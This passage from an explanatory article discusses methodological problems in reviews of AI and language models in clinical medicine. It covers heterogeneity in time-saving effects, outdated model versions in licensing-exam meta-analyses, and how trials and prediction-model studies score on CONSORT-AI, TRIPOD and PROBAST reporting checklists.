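The models do better on both tasks in the later year, but their overall share of wins falls by a third because researchers have moved to harder tests.

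An average effect can also hide differences between studies. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of how long clinicians take with and without a language model. On average, using a model added 0.4 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a saving of 4.2 minutes to an increase of 5.0. About 70% of the variation between the studies was beyond what chance would explain, which suggests that the effect differed from study to study.

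Two trials of assisted diagnosis show how this can happen. The certified software Prof. Valmed cut the time per case by 112 seconds for physicians, while a language model added 218 seconds for German medical students. The two effects average to an extra 53 seconds, which describes neither group. Knowing why one group saved time and the other didn't would be more useful. For instance, the students may have read the model's explanations to learn from them, or one system may have been faster to use.

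Wang and colleagues found that language models improved the quality of documentation, but factual error rates were still about 26% to 36%. They also found that clinicians using a model did not always do better than the model alone. They describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain, and recommend larger trials in ordinary practice that all measure the same main outcomes.

Reviews also go out of date quickly. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*, published in October 2025 after OpenAI had released GPT-5, includes at least 14 studies from 2023, all of which tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Two-thirds of the models in Chen and colleagues' review were also from OpenAI, and many were probably versions that doctors no longer use. An average over studies of older models is likely to underestimate how well a current model would do on the same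 questions, though it may still overestimate how well any model would do with real patients.

Reviewers can avoid much of this by reporting results separately for each task, each generation of models and each level of clinical training. Separating the results leaves fewer studies in each group and therefore wider intervals, but each result applies to a choice that a hospital might face. If reviewers calculate an average, they can also give the range to expect in a new setting, as researchers did for the model that predicted Covid-19 deaths.

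### Whether better reporting has meant better studies

Reports of randomised trials have become fairly complete. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials published after CONSORT-AI appeared and found that the median trial met 90% of the guideline's requirements. The number of trials is also progress, since Nagendran and colleagues found only two, although they covered a narrower range of AI systems.

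The missing details were often important, such as the version of the program and whether anyone else could access it or its code. A trial that left out only those two would still meet 12 of CONSORT-AI's 14 additional items (86%), but nobody could repeat it and be confident they were testing the same system.

According to Moons and colleagues, reviews have consistently found that most studies of AI prediction models are poorly conducted and poorly reported. Common faults include small samples, poor handling of missing data and inadequate measures of performance. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (2026) found that reporting is also poor in radiology. It notes that older checklists don't account for the variation in language models' answers or the risk of contamination.

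Reviewers often can't tell whether a study was poorly done or only poorly reported. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (2026), a review of models that predict a dangerous complication of pregnancy, kept the older version of PROBAST for this reason. Many of the studies it reviewed did not mention safeguards against data leakage, though some may have used them, so the new version would mostly have measured gaps in reporting.

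Scores from different checklists are also hard to compare. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (2026) assessed conventional models with the original TRIPOD and machine-learning models with TRIPOD+AI, which has additional requirements. If a study meets 20 of 25 requirements on an old checklist and two of the ten that a new version adds, its score falls from 80% to 63% although the study has not changed. The reviewers acknowledge this problem and also give results for each item, which allows a fairer comparison.

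The high score for trials doesn't show that CONSORT-AI improved their reporting either. Only 10 of the 65 trials reported using it, so most of the others may have met its requirements because trial researchers already had strict reporting habits. To measure the guideline's effect, a journal could ask a random half of its authors to complete the checklist when they submit a paper, then have reviewers who don't know which authors were asked rate the papers. This would test the effect on reporting, but testing whether a checklist leads to better studies would require giving it to researchers before they design them, for example through their funder. Only three of the 52 journals that published the trials endorsed or required CONSORT-AI, so most of them could still run the first experiment.
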